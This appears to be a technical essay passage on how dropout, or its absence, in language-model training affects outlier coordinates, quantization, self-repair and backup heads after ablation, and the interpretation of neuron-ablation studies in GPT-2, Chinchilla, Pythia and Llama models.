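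Language-model developers kept using dropout in fine-tuning after some of them had stopped using it in pretraining. BERT's developers fine-tuned with a dropout rate of 0.1 for two to four passes over each task's data. The documentation for T5 Version 1.1 advises turning dropout back on for fine-tuning, and *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* reports a fine-tuning rate of 0.1 on the layer outputs, the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks and the attention weights. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all their BERT models with dropout, whether or not they had used it in pretraining, at rates of 0.1 for SQuAD and 0.15 for MNLI.

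These recipes show what researchers considered sensible, but none of the four language-model examples compares fine-tuning with and without dropout. They are also weak evidence about current practice, because they predate or fall outside the way developers now fine-tune large chat models. They do show that a model pretrained without dropout may still have been fine-tuned with it. The T5 recipe, for example, masked individual MLP neurons during fine-tuning but not during pretraining.

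## What training without dropout means for analysing neurons in language models

Much of the detailed work on how language models work internally uses GPT-2, which OpenAI probably trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Most developers who publish their methods now pretrain without dropout. Models trained without it can still have special axes and can still compensate for missing components, although we might expect neither from what dropout does in small networks. We might also expect these models to depend more heavily on a few units, but whether they do is an open question.

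### Special axes from the optimizer

The activation function privileges the neuron axes in the MLP blocks at any dropout rate. The residual stream has no activation function, and the weight matrices that read from it and write to it could absorb any rotation of it. We might therefore expect the stream's coordinates to be arbitrary unless dropout on the block outputs singles them out.

Elhage and colleagues found otherwise in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates per token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value ever went above 6 or below −6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, and the kurtosis was far above the value of 3 that random directions would give.

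Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each block. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that has a single scale and doesn't subtract the mean. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

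Rounding was another possible explanation, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a model might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But when the researchers randomly rotated the trained model's residual stream, its loss barely changed from about 3.02.

They also trained models with rotations built in. In one, all the blocks shared the same coordinates, but a fixed random rotation separated these from the stream's coordinates. The stream's kurtosis was then almost exactly 3, and the outliers appeared in the blocks' coordinates instead. In another model, every read and write had its own random rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished there too. Both models trained about as well as the ordinary one. A transformer therefore doesn't need outliers on its axes, but something in training produces them when all the blocks share the same coordinates.

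That left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient lies along one axis, Adam changes only that coordinate. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore follows a path that depends on the choice of axes.

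Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible for the outliers. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* gives stronger evidence, because it trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent until the losses matched. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps and still lacked outliers, so insufficient training doesn't explain their absence. This is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in the other model, but one small model trained on children's stories can't establish that Adam is the main cause in every transformer.

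Neither study states whether its models used dropout. Elhage and colleagues call LayerNorm the one notable operation in a standard transformer that depends on the axes, which suggests they weren't also masking coordinates with dropout. If the model in the optimizer comparison used dropout, dropout alone didn't produce outliers, since none appeared with stochastic gradient descent. If it didn't use dropout, the outliers that appeared in the comparison arose without it.

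Outliers make an axis special but don't show what it represents, so a researcher who finds an extreme coordinate still has to work out what it responds to. Elhage and colleagues leave open what the outlier coordinates represent. The forum post mentions early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates, but gives no figures.

### Outliers at different dropout rates

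Removing dropout might make the coordinates more alike, even if it doesn't make them arbitrary. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) provide a relevant matched comparison in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, although they were studying how to make models cheaper to run.

Quantization stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. In the 8-bit version they used, the largest value in a token's activation vector sets the step size for the whole vector. If the largest value is 6, the steps are about 0.05 apart. If it is 60, they are about 0.5 apart, and any coordinate smaller than about 0.24 becomes zero. A single outlier can destroy information in the rest of the vector, so quantization should degrade a model more if it has strong outliers.

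Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with 6 billion parameters at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, for up to 75,000 steps. They masked the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, which singles out the residual stream's coordinates. Quantization reduced performance more at higher dropout rates. Before quantization, the model with a rate of 0.8 already performed poorly, but the others performed similarly to one another.

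This suggests that dropout, which disturbs coordinates during training, makes the finished model more sensitive to such disturbances. It may do so by strengthening outliers. In comparisons that varied one training setting at a time, models that quantization damaged more generally had LayerNorm scales that varied more between coordinates in many layers. But Ahmadian and colleagues also counted outlier coordinates directly and found no clear relation between the count and the damage, so the link between dropout and outliers is plausible but unproven.

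Other training choices also affected how much quantization harmed models trained without dropout. Quantization lowered performance by 0.09% with weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with weight decay of 0.001. Training in a 16-bit number format with a smaller range also made quantization more harmful. Two models trained without dropout can therefore differ considerably in how uneven their coordinates are, so a dropout rate of zero isn't enough to predict whether a model has strong outliers.

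### Backup heads in GPT-2

The idea that dropout produces spare components in language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

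They measured performance by subtracting the other name's logit from the right name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues use the term "name movers" for three heads in the later layers that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To disable these heads, the researchers replaced each one's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name to copy and kept what the sentences had in common. Disabling all three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

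After the ablation, other heads took over. Wang and colleagues examined what the eight with the most direct influence after the ablation did in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mainly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers called them backup name movers. They hypothesised that training with dropout had made the model able to withstand broken parts, and called for more work on the idea.

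The arithmetic of dropout gives this hypothesis limited support. If OpenAI applied dropout to GPT-2's attention weights at a rate of 0.1, a name mover would lose its link to the right name in one training example out of ten, so a second head doing the same job would help. But three such heads would all lose the link in only one example out of a thousand. Dropout could therefore explain why the model has several name movers, but it is a much weaker explanation for eight more heads in reserve. Dropout on the block outputs adds little support, because it removes scattered coordinates instead of whole heads.

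### Self-repair without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar effect in a model trained without ordinary dropout or any method that skips layers. The model had 7 billion parameters and belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and looked at the logit of its preferred answer.

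For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the final logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. The direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that compensated for the replacement. We might have expected the opposite, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

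In one example, when the researchers disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. This compensation, called self-repair, was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It correlated most closely with the direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. The repair was partial, so disabling a layer still lowered the logit on average.

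McGrath and colleagues say they disproved Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. That is right if the hypothesis is that self-repair *requires* dropout. But they disabled whole layers in a different model on a different task, so their experiment doesn't explain why GPT-2 has its particular backup heads. Dropout may still have strengthened self-repair that would have existed anyway.

They also suggest that training might sometimes break a component by accident, so that a network learns to withstand failures even without dropout. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

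### What the repair consists of

A component can appear to have a backup when a later component was actually cancelling part of its effect. Suppose one layer adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If we remove the first layer, the later layer's subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Compared with the first layer's direct effect of 1, 70% of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no backup took over.

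McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, an effect they call erasure. Erasure was weaker when the researchers disabled the attention layers supporting that answer. At layer 23, this weakening accounted for almost all of the compensation for the disabled attention. In earlier layers, changes in attention played a considerably larger part.

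*Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a similar effect in GPT-2, where two kinds of head compensate for missing name movers. Backup heads attend more to the correct name and raise its logit. Negative heads, which normally lower the logits of names they attend to, attend less to the correct name and so lower its logit less. Only the backup heads behave like the redundant components that dropout might have trained.

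Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers in all three families. The amount varied so much between tokens that averages are only a rough guide. For some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the logit of the correct next token.

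Part of the effect comes from the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer, with no other block after it, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

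where Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Almost 40% of the expected loss has disappeared, though no component has taken over the head's job.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they warn against treating the result as precise. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, but their calculation divides by the direct effect.

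Single neurons account for another part of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda disabled one late attention head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the smaller models, the neurons that compensated most had usually been opposing the head. The compensating neurons varied with the text. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

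Their more speculative explanation is that each layer refines a running prediction of the next token. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and a later head does it only if an earlier one hasn't. In support of this, the backup heads in GPT-2 also move names in ordinary text, and they begin moving names in the original task if they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers read. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to show self-repair.

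### Whether dropout contributes

All of these mechanisms can occur without dropout. The LayerNorm effect follows from the arithmetic of normalization, and erasure can look like repair whether or not components were dropped during training. Backup heads could come from dropout or from successive layers improving the model's prediction.

Removing parts of a model during training may strengthen self-repair. In experiments by Elhoushi and colleagues, models trained with layer dropout tolerated the removal of layers much better than matched models trained without it. That result concerns whole layers, so it doesn't establish that masking coordinates or attention weights has a similar effect on heads.

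A direct test would be fairly easy because Liu and colleagues released the language models they trained with and without dropout, including matched versions of Pythia. Researchers could disable the same number of heads in each version and measure how much of the direct effect later components restore. They would need to separate the effects of LayerNorm, erasure and increased activity in other heads, because only the last resembles a backup. They should also compare checkpoints with equal loss.

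### Reliance on a few units

In many transformers, removing dropout takes away less protection against the loss of neurons than results from image classifiers would suggest. Morcos and colleagues found that dropout protected image classifiers when the fraction of units removed was below the dropout rate, which would suggest that a language model trained without dropout might depend critically on a few neurons.

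The original transformer's dropout didn't act on the neurons inside the MLP blocks, so a model trained this way is never trained with a particular MLP neuron removed. It is also never trained with a coordinate of the residual stream removed, because the mask affects only what one block adds. If a coordinate holds 50 and a block adds 1, for example, then with a dropout rate of 0.1 the result during training is either 50 or about 51.1. Ablating the coordinate sets it to zero, a much larger change than any single mask makes.

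BERT depended on a few coordinates despite its dropout rate of 0.1. According to *PreQuant* (2023), Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found that models of this type were surprisingly fragile. Disabling a very small number of features in the layer outputs harmed both the prediction of missing words and performance on downstream tasks. These features had unusually large LayerNorm parameters and appeared in the same positions throughout the model. Dropout therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do without any particular coordinate.

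GPT-2 also depended heavily on its first MLP layer, even though it was trained with dropout. Wang and colleagues found that it could still complete their sentences after losing any other single MLP layer. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, yet it often compensated for the loss of an attention layer. Dropout therefore doesn't always prevent a model from depending on a few parts, and training without it doesn't always cause that dependence.

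Studies of different models can't show whether dropout reduces reliance on single neurons on average, because the models differ in size, training data and task as well as in dropout. Liu and colleagues' MEND editing result comes from matched models, but it measures ease of editing rather than reliance on single neurons.

In a matched ablation study, researchers would also have to choose carefully which neurons to remove. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If we remove ten at random, the chance of hitting one particular neuron is about 0.3%, so an average over random ablations could make a model look robust even if losing that neuron would severely harm its performance. Researchers would need to remove neurons in order of influence, as well as at random, in models trained with dropout on the MLP neurons, with dropout only on the block outputs, and with no dropout.

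### Applying ablation results from GPT-2 to newer models

In newer models, as in GPT-2, a component can matter even if removing it has little effect, because other components can compensate. This self-repair appears in several model families and doesn't depend on dropout, so it can't be ignored in models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may even be *more* likely to withstand ablation. It is therefore safer to measure both the direct and the total effect, and to disable likely substitutes together.

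Details are much less safe to carry over. Name movers in GPT-2 have eight backups, but a newer model may not have the same heads or the same number of backups. Even in GPT-2, the account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their proposed circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the circuit's logit difference and the model's were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit passed easier tests that removed random heads or one known type of head, so such tests may not reveal what is missing.

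The ablation method can also affect the result. Setting a head's output to zero can considerably reduce the norm of the residual stream, which makes LayerNorm scale up what remains much more. In a small Pythia model, zeroing one head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution to that logit was positive. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed during the test. A GPT-2 result that used zero ablation and a newer one that substituted outputs from other text may differ because of the method alone.

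Self-repair is a smaller problem when the aim is only to find which components matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are far more important than the rest, so these usually stand out even if ablation underestimates their effects. Components near the cut-off for importance are more likely to be misclassified.

### Masking neurons at test time

Researchers can also mask neurons in a trained model to learn how it handles a particular input. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use this to detect questions outside a model's specialty. They expect a specialised model to store familiar knowledge more redundantly, so its answers to familiar questions should survive the loss of more neurons. They base this expectation partly on Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument.

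The researchers define a layer's dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of its neurons whose removal changes the model's answer. To estimate it, they list the neurons most active when the model generates the last token of its answer, then disable more and more of them. After each round, GPT-4o, a separate language model, judges whether the new answer still means the same as the original. Because they try only one order of removal, the estimate can be higher than the true minimum.

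The test compares a question's tolerance with those of questions known to be within the specialty, to decide whether it is unusually low. Suppose there are 99 such questions and only two have a tolerance as low as the new question's. The new question's p-value is then (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, so it is flagged at a threshold of 0.05. If questions within the specialty all come from the same distribution, this threshold wrongly flags at most 5% of them. The full method repeats the test in three layers and combines the p-values.

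Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two models based on Llama 2, one specialised in eye medicine and the other in mental health. The unfamiliar questions were about COVID-19 and other areas of medicine. The method did 2% to 37% better than three alternatives on their standard measure of detection. All three alternatives used the same masking procedure as the method and differed only in how they turned tolerances into a decision. The comparison therefore supports the way the method combines its scores, but doesn't establish that masking works better than other ways of detecting unfamiliar questions.

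The results are also weak evidence about redundancy. As with the ablation curves for image classifiers, an answer may stay the same because it started with a much higher score than the alternatives, rather than because several neurons store the same knowledge.

Despite the method's name, Gupta and colleagues target highly active neurons instead of random ones, so the tolerance they measure can't be compared directly with a training dropout rate. Applying random masks with rescaling to matched models at several rates would better show what dropout changed. If dropout mainly makes a network robust to losing random neurons, models trained with it should keep their answers under heavier masking than models trained without it, at least up to their own dropout rate.
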